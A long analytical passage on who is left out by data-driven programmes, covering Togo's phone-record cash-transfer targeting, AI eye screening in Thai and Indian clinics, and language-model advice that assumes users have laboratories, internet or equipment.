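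2. In September 2020, interviewers phoned people who probably lived in the poorest cantons and asked about their households and possessions. About 35 per cent of those called completed the interview, which left 8,915 usable answers. Measuring what a household consumes takes too long by phone, so the researchers estimated it with a *proxy means test*, a formula that predicts consumption from a dozen easily reported facts.
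3. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of when, where and for how long subscribers had called, but not what they said. A model learned which patterns of phone use went with low consumption in the survey.
4. The model then estimated the consumption of every subscriber. People who registered from the chosen cantons qualified if their estimate was below $1.25 a day. There was enough money for about 29 per cent of them.

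Payments began in November 2020 and ran for five months, at about $14 a month for women and $12 for men. More than 140,000 people received $10 million in total, according to *Access to Cash*, a summary by the non-profit data.org.

The model's estimates were only moderately accurate. Their correlation with the proxy means test was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Much of that accuracy came from location, since a model that used only where people made their calls reached 0.35. The proxy means test was itself an estimate that captured about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption across the country. An earlier national survey had measured consumption directly through home interviews. Among its rural households, the phone model's correlation was 0.44 with the proxy means test but only 0.31 with measured consumption.

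Everyone in the phone survey had a working phone, so the model's training world contained nobody without one.

### What the accuracy figures compare

Aiken and colleagues measured exclusion errors as the share of the poorest 29 per cent whom a method leaves out. They used the phone survey to measure these errors for the rural programme, and the earlier household survey to measure them for a hypothetical national programme.

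| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Index of household possessions | 70% | 46% |
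| Ten-question poverty scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |
| Random draw | 70% | 71% |

Suppose the rural cantons have 1,000 phone users, of whom 290 count as the poorest, and there is money for 290 payments. Using the phone model, 136 of those payments would go to the poorest people. Choosing by prefecture would reach 113 of them, choosing by canton 96, and a lottery about 87. The model does better than the geographic methods, which were the main alternative the government considered, but it still misses more than half of the poorest.

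The study's best-known result is that the phone method cut exclusion errors by 4–21 per cent compared with the geographic options. These are relative changes. The error rate fell from 67 to 53 per cent in the rural programme (a 21 per cent cut) and from 52 to 50 per cent in the national simulation (a 4 per cent cut). In the rural programme, which actually ran, the improvement was 13–21 per cent.

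The phone method's exclusion errors were also 9–35 per cent higher than those of methods that need a full social registry. This range comes entirely from the national simulation, where the phone method missed 50 per cent of the poorest people and the registry methods missed 46, 40 and 37 per cent. The simulation may overstate what a registry would achieve, because the researchers built and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate as they get older. It is unknown how a good registry would have performed in the 100 poorest cantons. The one registry-style method the researchers could test there, an index of possessions, did no better than a lottery, but it used only ten items.

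However, the comparison also favours the phone method, because it leaves out people without phones. Of the 6,171 households in the national survey, Aiken and colleagues could use only the 4,171 that had given a phone number with recent activity. Households that gave no number consumed an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that did. A programme with a registry could find some of these poorer households and pay them in cash, but the simulation does not count this advantage.

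The fairness results have the same limit, because the researchers tested only heads of households with active phones. Within that group, the phone method was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. In rural Togo, 33 per cent of women owned a phone in 2018–19, compared with 71 per cent of men.

### Who dropped out before the model's prediction

Unusually for a study of this kind, Aiken and colleagues also counted the people lost at every other step, using voter rolls, surveys and the programme's own records. The ranges in the table's middle column reflect how far those sources disagree. Even the number of adults in Togo was uncertain. The right-hand column comes from the working-paper version, *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021), which follows the poorest 29 per cent of people in the phone survey through the process.

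| Condition | Share who met it | Poorest phone users still included |
|---|---|---|
| Has a voter card | 83–98% of adults | 99.8% |
| Has a SIM card and access to a phone | 50–85% of people | Not measured (everyone surveyed had one) |
| Made a call or sent a text between March and September 2020 | 72–97% of SIM cards that registered | Not measured (everyone surveyed had done so) |
| Tried to register | 35–46% of voters in the area | 60.4% |
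| Succeeded in registering | 72% of those who tried | 47.5% |
| Selected by the model | 47% of the poorest phone users | 28.8% |

Of every 100 poor phone users, 29 were selected for aid and the model rejected 19. The other 52 never registered: 39 didn't try, and 13 tried and failed. Even among people who had phones, almost three-quarters of exclusions therefore happened before the model made a prediction.

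Those figures understate the model's importance, because it came last and could reject only people who had reached that stage. A perfect model would have raised the share of poor phone users reached from 29 to about 47 per cent, as would getting all phone users to register and keeping the same model.

To register, people had to answer five questions in a text menu, which required basic reading and some familiarity with phones. Those who succeeded needed four attempts on average. Aiken and colleagues classified people who never tried under "programme awareness", but the figures do not separate those who had not heard of Novissi from those who thought they would fail or did not want the money. The count also seems to cover only the first two months. About 486,000 SIM cards had registered by August 2021, compared with roughly 177,000 in this count, so some of the missing people probably applied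 later.

Almost all the survey's respondents had a voter card, but this is probably not true of the whole population. The result suggests that people without a voter card often have no phone either, and so were never surveyed.

The share of the poorest people reached is much lower when those without phones are counted. In 2018–19, 50 per cent of people in rural areas owned a phone and 77 per cent of households had one. If the same shares applied to the poorest people, the programme would have reached between 14 and 22 per cent of them (0.288 × 0.5 and 0.288 × 0.77). This estimate is rough. Phone ownership had probably risen by late 2020, which would raise it, but the poorest people are less likely than others to own phones, which would lower it.

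### Why one SIM card is not one person

The model treated each SIM card as a person with a level of poverty, but in rural Togo several people may use the same phone. In *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*, Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock (2021) measured phone sharing using the phone companies' records for October 2020. Each record shows which SIM card made a call and which slot in which phone held it. They counted a SIM card as shared if it appeared in more than one slot during the month, and a slot as shared if it held more than one SIM card.

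Across the whole network, 22 per cent of SIM cards and 7 per cent of slots were shared. Among people who registered for the rural programme, the figures were 33 and 12 per cent. Slots linked to women were 17 per cent more likely to be shared than those linked to men, and slots in rural areas were 37 per cent more likely to be shared than those in cities.

Aiken and colleagues consider these figures underestimates. If a husband and wife use the same SIM card in the same phone, the records look as though one person made all the calls. The figures also include some false cases of sharing, because one person who moves a SIM card between the two slots of their own phone counts as sharing. A few slots held more than 1,000 SIM cards in a month and were probably public payphones.

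Sharing phones and SIM cards caused problems at three points in the programme. Each SIM card could register only one voter card, so two adults with one SIM card between them could not both apply. The call records also might not reflect the applicant's own phone use. Field staff often saw men register their wives' voter cards on their own phones, because women received larger payments, so the model estimated the wife's poverty from her husband's calls. Finally, the money went to the phone, so whoever controlled the phone could take it.

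As one remedy, the researchers suggest helping people who share phones to buy their own SIM cards, which cost far less than phones. In the rural programme, this would not have helped anyone who bought a card in November, because the model could score only SIM cards with a call or text between March and September 2020. As many as 27 per cent of the SIM cards that registered in November and December had no such record. Some were rarely used second cards, but others may have belonged to people who bought them to apply.

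The payments also increased SIM card sharing. The programme randomly assigned eligible people to be paid immediately or several months later, and SIM cards in the group paid first were 8 to 11 per cent more likely to be shared. The increase is small, but it works against one reason for paying by phone, which was to keep people apart during a pandemic.

### Households without phones in Afghanistan

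The Togo study could not test how a method based on phone records works for households that have none. An earlier study in Afghanistan could, because its surveyors had visited people at home. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2020) used a government programme for "ultra-poor" households in 80 villages of Balkh province. Villagers had ranked their neighbours by wealth, and officials had then visited the poorest to check them against six criteria, such as having no adult man who earned an income. The researchers treated the resulting classification as correct and tested whether phone records could reproduce it.

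They scored each method by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that is not ultra-poor. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For the 535 households whose phone records they could obtain, the phone method scored 0.68, close to the 0.71 for measured consumption and the 0.73 for an index of possessions.

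Of ultra-poor households, 28 per cent had no phone, compared with 12 per cent of other households. When the researchers added the households without phones and put them last in the queue for aid, the phone method's score fell to 0.51. When they put them first, it stayed at 0.68. The model and the records were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the programme treated people missing from the data.

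Whether phoneless households are ranked first or last matters less when aid is very scarce. If the programme could serve only about 5 per cent of households, roughly the share who were ultra-poor, the phone method selected 11 per cent of the ultra-poor with phoneless households first and 12 per cent with them last. Both results are poor, though a random draw would select only 5 per cent. When phoneless households came first, they outnumbered the places, so the programme would in effect choose among them by lottery and never use the model.

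Putting phoneless households first works only where lacking a phone is a good sign of poverty. Aiken and colleagues also warn that people may hide their phones once they learn the rule. Only one phone company had supplied its records, and a further 1,807 households had phones that did not match those records, mostly because they used another network or had not used the phone in those months. With these households included, the phone method did about as well as chance, no matter where in the priority order it placed people without records.

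### The case for an imperfect system

Supporters of the phone method argue that it was imperfect but better than the alternatives, which were a cruder system or a long delay. *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that studies anti-poverty programmes, stresses that building a registry during the pandemic was impractical. The researchers' own experience supports this. They had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 but postponed it indefinitely when infections rose again.

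The money also helped people. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) used the random assignment to compare people who had been paid with people still waiting. In surveys, those who had been paid reported better food security and mental health. Waiting a year or more for a better list would have delayed these benefits.

This is a good argument for using the model instead of choosing whole areas, but a weaker one for using it instead of the best simple rule in the study, which was to give priority to farm workers. That rule missed 59 per cent of the poorest people in the rural programme, compared with the model's 53 per cent, and did slightly better than the model in the national simulation. The government could have applied it without any call records, because the voter register already listed occupations. The model's advantage of about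 six points in the rural programme also depended on fresh data. In a separate test, using a survey and phone records that were roughly 18 months old cut the model's precision by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as it had gained over choosing by area.

The emergency also does not explain why people without phones had no other way to get the money. Aiken and colleagues point out that the government had already decided to pay everyone by phone, so the model added only one exclusion of this kind, the need for recent calls. But that means the payment system excluded people without phones, and improving the model cannot fix that. Aiken and colleagues recommend other ways to register and be paid, along with appeals and manual enrolment. During lockdown, these would have required some contact between officials and the public, but it could have been limited to the people whom the phone system could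 not reach.

For public health reasons, nobody surveyed the rural population after the programme to find out who had been left out. Phone records could not have replaced such a survey. When Aiken and colleagues tried to measure the programme's benefits from changes in phone use, they did not find the improvements that people had reported in the surveys. Choosing training data more carefully is unlikely to help much either. In *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022) simulated several ways of choosing whom to survey in Togo, including surveying more people in regions where the model did badly. None was clearly better than a random sample, and in every version the model learned only from households with phone records.

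### Later use in Bangladesh

The method has since been used outside emergencies. In January 2024, GiveDirectly began paying $300 each to 22,000 households in rural Cox's Bazar, in south-eastern Bangladesh, using phone records to find the poorest 21 per cent. Households without phones were ineligible, according to slides by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues. Only 4 per cent of households had no phone, so the rule excluded far fewer people than it would have in rural Togo. But if all these households were among the poorest 21 per cent, they would make up 19 per cent of those the programme was meant to reach.

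*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, a 2025 paper using data from Bangladesh and Togo, compares the phone method with slower ones that can be used when there is no emergency. It finds that proxy means tests, which rely on household surveys, are the most accurate. Phone records give better value when a programme has little money relative to the number of households it must screen, because a survey then uses up too much of the budget. In the Afghan study, a proxy means test cost an estimated $4 per household, while checking one more household by phone records cost almost nothing. The 2025 paper estimates that the phone method would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes. GiveDirectly, which wants to expand the approach, says it "matched survey-based methods" in Bangladesh, which is more favourable than the paper's finding on accuracy.

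J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* recommends adding phone records to traditional methods when there is time and data for both. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their review of the field, *Poverty Mapping*, and list whom the data represent as one of the field's persistent problems. Research on the predictions continues with World Bank support. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) tests them in four countries, using records of calls, texts, airtime purchases, mobile data and mobile money. The researchers started with the phone number of at least one member of each household, so the results again describe only households with a phone.

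## Eye screening by AI in Thai clinics

In Togo and India, people missed out because they lacked a phone, a card or an up-to-date record. An eye-screening system that Google tried in Thailand depended instead on what the clinic had, including its camera, lighting and internet connection, none of which patients could supply.

The system looks for *diabetic retinopathy*, in which diabetes causes blood vessels in the retina, at the back of the eye, to leak or become blocked. Without treatment, half of eyes with severe cases of the most advanced form go blind within five years, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Laser treatment and injections make blindness much less likely, so it is very important to find the disease early.

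Thailand had too few doctors to screen for diabetic retinopathy. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) count 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 kilometres or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise. The health ministry began a national programme in 2013 to screen 60 per cent of diabetic patients in each region, but it reached fewer than half each year.

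Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that many nurses could see that a retina was abnormal but could not tell how severe the disease was. Nurses usually emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and the answers took another one to two weeks. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

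### Accuracy in validation

A screening test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Google developed its model from more than 130,000 retinal photographs. In a 2016 test on American and French photographs, sensitivity was between 87 and 98 per cent and specificity between 93 and 99 per cent, depending on the photographs and on how readily the researchers set the model to flag disease.

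Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues then tested the AI system on about 25,000 pictures from the Thai programme. It detected 97 per cent of those showing moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 74 per cent for the programme's graders, who were nurses, technicians and doctors. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 96 per cent compared with the graders' 98.

Both sensitivities are probably overestimates. Specialists had mostly re-examined pictures on which the model and the graders disagreed, so a mistake that both made usually counted as a correct answer. When the researchers corrected for this using a sample of the pictures on which the two had agreed, sensitivity fell to 86 per cent for the model and 61 per cent for the graders.

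Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues also left 4,595 of 29,943 pictures (15 per cent) out of the test because the model, the grader or both had marked them as too poor to grade. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's performance. In a clinic, patients with such pictures still need a result.

### What happened in the clinics

Beede and her colleagues at Google visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. They interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients, while a separate trial measured the model's accuracy. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) calls this fieldwork the first study of how nurses use AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy.

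MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or had dark areas that could hide signs of disease. Equipment probably contributed too. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, which used pictures taken in the national programme in 2015 and 2017, lists cameras with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. In the 2019 validation, the model worked well across different cameras, but only on pictures that passed the quality check.

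Several clinics also had slow internet connections. The system had to upload every picture to Google's servers for grading, so screening was slow no matter how good the model was. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

When the system rejected a picture, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The trip could cost the patient a day's pay, and it was harder for people without a car. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a picture to get it accepted. They found rejections especially frustrating when they could see no disease in the picture and thought the trip unnecessary.

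When the system worked, nurses could identify a patient with disease immediately and refer them sooner. Some also hoped it would support their judgement with doctors who dismissed their readings. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

During the study, the team changed the rule for refused pictures so that eye specialists would review each one alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient had to travel. Beede says this override reduced unnecessary journeys and missed work. However, it put some work back on the specialists whose shortage was the reason for using AI.

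### How refusing pictures protects the accuracy figure

As in face matching, the developers set a threshold, and the model grades only pictures whose quality score is above it. Raising the threshold removes the hardest pictures, which usually improves accuracy on the rest, but more patients leave without a result. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, confirm that the company set the threshold to favour diagnostic accuracy, and add that each institution could in principle have its own.

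Suppose three clinics each screen 1,000 patients, and the model is right for 95 per cent of those it grades. Patients whose pictures it refuses to grade get a correct answer only by seeing a specialist, and half of them make the trip. The lowest and highest refusal rates in this example, 8 and 39 per cent, are the range that Retinal Physician's review *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives for pictures in a later Thai trial.

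| Patients refused | Accuracy on graded patients | Correct answer the same day | Correct answer eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 95% | 87% | 91% |
| 21% | 95% | 75% | 86% |
| 39% | 95% | 58% | 77% |

In the second row, for example, the model grades 790 patients, 750 of them correctly. Another 105 get their answer from a specialist, which brings the total to 855 out of 1,000. An evaluation that counted only graded patients would rate all three clinics the same.

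Refusals can do more damage than this if people with the disease are more likely to be refused. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this at a diabetes centre in north-east Germany, where IDx-DR, an American system, was tested on 1,716 patients without drops to widen their pupils. It gave no result for a third of them, mostly because of poor picture quality. It found 90 per cent of those with more than mild retinopathy among patients who got a result, but 53 per cent among all patients.

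If refusals had been spread evenly, the second figure would have been about 60 per cent. The study's counts imply that IDx-DR gave no result for 42 per cent of patients with more than mild disease, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Age may explain part of the difference, because patients with more advanced disease were older on average. Brant and colleagues found that Google's system in India refused 33 per cent of pictures from people over 60 and 15 per cent of those from younger people. They suggest that older people more often have clouded eyes or pupils that do not open wide enough.

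There is still a good case for refusing poor pictures, because wrongly telling patients they are healthy may be worse than sending them on an unnecessary journey. When Thai graders' assessments of whether a picture was good enough differed from the model's, specialists agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time. Poschkamp and colleagues compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, which grades even pictures it marks as poor. They assumed that every patient who had no result, or whose result showed more than mild disease, would see an ophthalmologist.

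| Program | Patients sent to an ophthalmologist | Patients with more than mild disease missed |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 18 |
| RetCAD, standard setting | 369 | 80 |
| RetCAD, set to refer on weaker signs | 766 | 15 |

IDx-DR missed far fewer patients than RetCAD did on its standard setting, but referred many more. On its cautious setting, RetCAD did about as well as IDx-DR with fewer referrals, so refusing pictures is not the only way to avoid missing disease. The researchers chose that setting using the same patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere.

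In Thailand, the model also had to be compared with graders, who found 74 per cent of cases. Suppose it refused 21 per cent of people with the disease and none of them reached a specialist. With a sensitivity of 97 per cent on the rest, it would find 77 per cent of cases, slightly more than the graders. If it refused 42 per cent, as IDx-DR did in Germany, it would find only 56 per cent. A strict quality check is therefore much easier to defend where refused patients can see a specialist, and accuracy on graded pictures doesn't show whether they can.

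### What followed in Thailand and India

The main Thai trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020 at nine primary care sites. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients. The model detected sight-threatening disease with a sensitivity of 91 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The retina specialists who checked every picture as a safeguard had a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity about the same as the model's.

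The trial confirmed that the model could match specialists in working clinics, but excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph. It referred 31.5 per cent of patients, a figure that combines those with signs of disease, those with poor eyesight and those whose pictures the system had refused.

In their commentary on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) wrote that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions. They also noted the assumption that patients referred by the system can get treatment. Where specialists are scarce, more screening could just lengthen the waiting list.

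Yuan and Lee thought there was no proof that instant results made patients more likely to follow up. The evidence has since improved. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend a specialist appointment. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, described in *Retinal Physician*, everyone offered AI screening at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22 per cent of those referred elsewhere. For patients whose pictures the system accepts, AI screening can remove the journey that stops many people from being examined.

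At Aravind Eye Hospitals, Google's partner in India, staff took up to three photographs of each eye. If all of them failed, staff used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. At the smaller "vision centres", an ophthalmologist also reviewed cases remotely, so patients whose pictures were refused still got a doctor's opinion.

Brant and colleagues checked 4,537 pictures, one per patient, from 45 of these sites between 2019 and 2023. On gradable pictures, sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0 per cent and specificity was 96.4 per cent. The few advanced cases that the model under-graded still qualified for referral. But the model rejected 20.9 per cent of the pictures as ungradable, about the same proportion as in the Thai clinics, while a panel of American ophthalmologists found 13.1 per cent ungradable. It therefore rejected at least 351 pictures that the specialists could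 read. The share of patients referred because of ungradable pictures could be higher or lower than 20.9 per cent, because an ungradable picture of one eye was enough for a referral but a retake could make it unnecessary.

Some eye-screening programs work without a connection. An eye institute in Pune, in western India, tested one that runs on a handheld, smartphone-based camera. It detected diabetic retinopathy and two other eye diseases with high accuracy, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study*. Such a program would have avoided the slow uploads in the Thai clinics, but it would not have made blurred pictures easier to grade.

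Choosing a product is also difficult. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, which compared several programs for use in India, found sensitivities from 60 to 98 per cent and specificities from 14 to 96 per cent. A skilled research optometrist took the pictures used to evaluate the best performer. A busy nurse in a badly lit room may not get pictures as good, so the program could do worse in ordinary clinics.

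*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that Google and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia had provided more than a million screenings by March 2026. Patients can now get a result in as little as two minutes. The announcement does not give the number of pictures refused.

Thailand plans to expand AI screening much further. In November 2026, its health ministry and the drug company Bayer were promoting AI retinal screening with a target of 4 million people, according to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook (2026). If the software rejected the pictures of a fifth of them, about 800,000 people would need a specialist to look at their pictures or examine their eyes. That would be more than 500 extra patients for each of the 1,500 ophthalmologists Thailand had in 2019.

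## Language models that assume a well-equipped user

Someone who lives far from a laboratory, or teaches in a school without internet, can get clear, accurate advice from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have no way of following it. Such failures are rarely as visible as the one in the Thai clinic, where the eye-screening system rejected a blurred picture and the nurse could see that something had gone wrong.

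Such an answer helps only people who can reach the assistant and carry out its advice with what they have. Reaching it usually takes a smartphone or computer, a connection and money for data. As with identity checks, better answers cannot help people who never reach the assistant.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a mother in a village where malaria is common writes: "My six-year-old has had a fever and chills since yesterday. What should I do?" Both replies below are invented.

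| Reply that assumes a laboratory nearby | Reply that does not |
|---|---|
| Take him to a clinic today for a blood smear and a full blood count. Start treatment once the laboratory has confirmed the cause. | Have him tested for malaria today. Many health workers carry a finger-prick test that takes about 20 minutes and needs no laboratory. If nobody near you can test him today, ask a health worker or pharmacist about treating him for malaria without a test. If he has a fit, is hard to wake or cannot drink, leave for the hospital at once. How far is your nearest clinic? |

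A doctor would probably find no medical errors in the first reply, but it depends on the unstated domain assumption that the family can get a laboratory result today. If the laboratory is a day's journey away, following the reply means delaying treatment for a disease that can kill a child quickly. The second reply also makes assumptions, such as that a health worker has test kits in stock, but a family without such a health worker would still learn which signs mean they should leave for the hospital. The first reply is shorter and arguably better for a family living next door to a hospital, since a blood smear also helps show how severe the infection is.

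Some researchers argue that the correct answer to a medical question can differ from place to place. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reviews their work, including workshops with citizens and health professionals across Latin America. The workshops' organisers concluded that health advice must account for infrastructure, geography and local logistics as well as language and manners.

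If a model answers the same question differently in Swahili and Swedish, the difference could be an error or a sensible adjustment to what local clinics can do. A test that counts every difference between languages as a mistake may therefore count sensible adjustments as errors. Language is also a poor guide to what equipment is available, because a Swahili speaker may live in Stockholm.

The review also describes a test in which medical models defaulted to Western treatments where African health systems would prescribe something else. Recommending a Western treatment is a fault if patients cannot get it, but a herbal remedy that everyone can get is better advice only if it works.

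### Lesson plans for poorly equipped schools

The benchmark *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem more directly. It tests nine language models on 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback on a pupil's work. Labels describe each task's setting, and the resource labels cover whether the area is rich or poor in resources, whether the class has textbooks and a projection screen, and whether pupils have internet and devices in class, at home or both. For about a quarter of the tasks, the researchers combined the resource labels into a single level of low, mixed or high.

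Another language model marks each answer against a list of criteria, each worth up to ten points:

score = (points for criteria met − penalties) ÷ total points available

An answer that does not suit the available resources loses 5 points in a well-resourced setting and 10 where resources are scarce.

Suppose a teacher without internet asks for a lesson plan and gets one built around an online video. The benchmark's ten standard criteria for sequencing a lesson are worth 64 points. If the plan earns 60 of them and loses 10 for the video, it scores 50/64, or 78 per cent. The teacher cannot use the plan, but the penalty lowers its score by only 16 percentage points. Real tasks have further criteria, which usually reduce the penalty's effect even more. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that the total score under-represents such violations.

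The table gives results for the three best and two weakest models overall. The margins of error are rough estimates from the published standard errors, assuming that scores vary as much within each group of tasks as across the whole benchmark.

| Model | Low-resource tasks | High-resource tasks | Difference (points) | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.7% | 86.6% | −0.9 | ±3.8 |
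| GPT 5.4 | 86.9% | 85.7% | +1.2 | ±3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 84.3% | −3.0 | ±4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | −7.2 | ±7.0 |
| Magistral Small | 35.0% | 40.2% | −5.2 | ±7.7 |

Eight of the nine models did worse on low-resource tasks. Edgell and colleagues suggest this is because models default to "resource-rich assumptions". They may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Only 39 of the 1,000 tasks are labeled low-resource, and every model got the same 39, so a few unusually hard ones would lower every model's score. The doubled penalty also means that a model would score lower in the low-resource setting even if it made the same mistakes equally often in both. For the leading models, which already have successors, any difference is too small for this benchmark to detect.

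It is also uncertain how well the tasks represent poor schools. A group of 221 teachers and other specialists from 45 countries checked a sample and rated the tasks as highly authentic. But just over half of them were based in five European countries, so many may never have taught a class without textbooks.

### Health advice and local care

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests health answers with a benchmark called HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create the benchmark, which has 5,000 realistic scenarios in 49 languages and 48,000 marking points. One of its seven themes, global health, includes whether an answer suits the care and supplies available where the person lives.

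The most recent detailed scores for this theme come from the evaluations of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-4o, an older model, failed to adjust to the local context in 13.7 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent for the fast version of GPT-5 and zero for the slower version that reasons before it answers. These rates cover only criteria on which doctors agreed, so they leave out cases where doctors might dispute how much local conditions should change the advice.

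In a newer comparison, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with replies from several models. GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, made two errors less often than the physicians did: failing to tailor its answer to local healthcare and failing to ask for context it needed. OpenAI does not give rates for either error.

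The result is encouraging, particularly because people with little money are likely to use the free version. However, the doctors were writing to strangers, so they lacked a local doctor's knowledge of which laboratory is open and what the pharmacy has in stock. OpenAI also uses doctors' feedback to define good answers and improve its models. If the judges came from the same network of doctors, they may have favoured replies shaped by their own preferences.

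Scores for the newest models do not show global health separately. On HealthBench Professional, a related test, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 63.4 per cent for Astra, 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 52.1 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's score may be out of date, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records a later correction to the model's HealthBench results because of a misconfigured evaluation. Other researchers could measure performance on global health with the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, a version of the original test for outside evaluators, which reports each theme separately if the user turns that option on.

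### Who should supply the missing detail

Advice may be useless because the model failed or because the question left something out. Adding the missing detail and asking again can show which. If a user adds that the nearest laboratory is a day away and the model still recommends going there, the model is at fault. If the advice changes, the model could use the detail but had not been given it.

On L2-Bench, the leading models did about as well on low-resource tasks as on others, which suggests that they can usually work within resource limits when the prompt states them. This evidence is only partial because some of the benchmark's tasks describe the setting more fully than others. A cleaner experiment would ask every question twice, once with the limits stated and once without.

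It would be unfair to blame the mother for not mentioning laboratories, because she does not know that the answer will depend on one. She knows what her village has, so the assistant could use its information about what each treatment requires to ask her what is available.

Asking has a cost, and an assistant that queried every detail would be unbearable. A reasonable rule is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

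where *p* is the chance that the missing detail would make the advice unsuitable, *L* is the harm that unsuitable advice would do, and *c* is the cost of the extra question. For a cake recipe, *L* is a ruined cake. For a feverish child, even a small *p* justifies asking.

A follow-up question also depends on the person being able to reply. Someone using a neighbour's phone, or the last of their data, may get only one answer. For them it is safer to state the assumption or add a fallback, such as what to do if nobody can test the child today. The second reply about malaria does this, so its closing question can improve the advice without delaying it.

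L2-Bench gives little credit for any of this. Of the 64 points for sequencing a lesson, 4 are for noticing missing information and stating what the plan assumes. Each task ends after one reply, so an assistant that only asked the teacher what equipment she had would earn at most those 4 points. Developers who trained a model to do well on such a test would teach it to guess what equipment a teacher has.

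Ordinary user ratings could have a similar effect. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask about a child's fever live near a laboratory. Most of them will prefer a shorter reply that assumes a laboratory is nearby, and a developer who follows the average rating will make it the default. The other five will get worse advice, and people who cannot reach the assistant cannot rate it.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks "focused questions when the answer could change the outcome", which is close to the rule above. Deciding which gaps are routine is difficult, because someone who has always lived near a laboratory may think it safe to assume that others do too.

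### Who can reach an assistant

About a quarter of the world's population does not use the internet, and national averages can hide who those people are. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) examines AI tools for the roughly 285 million people who speak Bengali. In Bangladesh, 36.5 per cent of people in rural areas use the internet, compared with 71.4 per cent in urban areas. An online tutor meant for village children who have no qualified teacher would therefore be out of reach for most people in rural areas.

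Household figures overstate people's access. A survey may count a family of five with one smartphone as connected, even if the father takes the phone to work and his daughter can use it for only ten minutes in the evening. That is enough time to look up a word but not to follow a programming course. Few families in Bangladesh could use a computer instead, since only 9.2 per cent of households own one.

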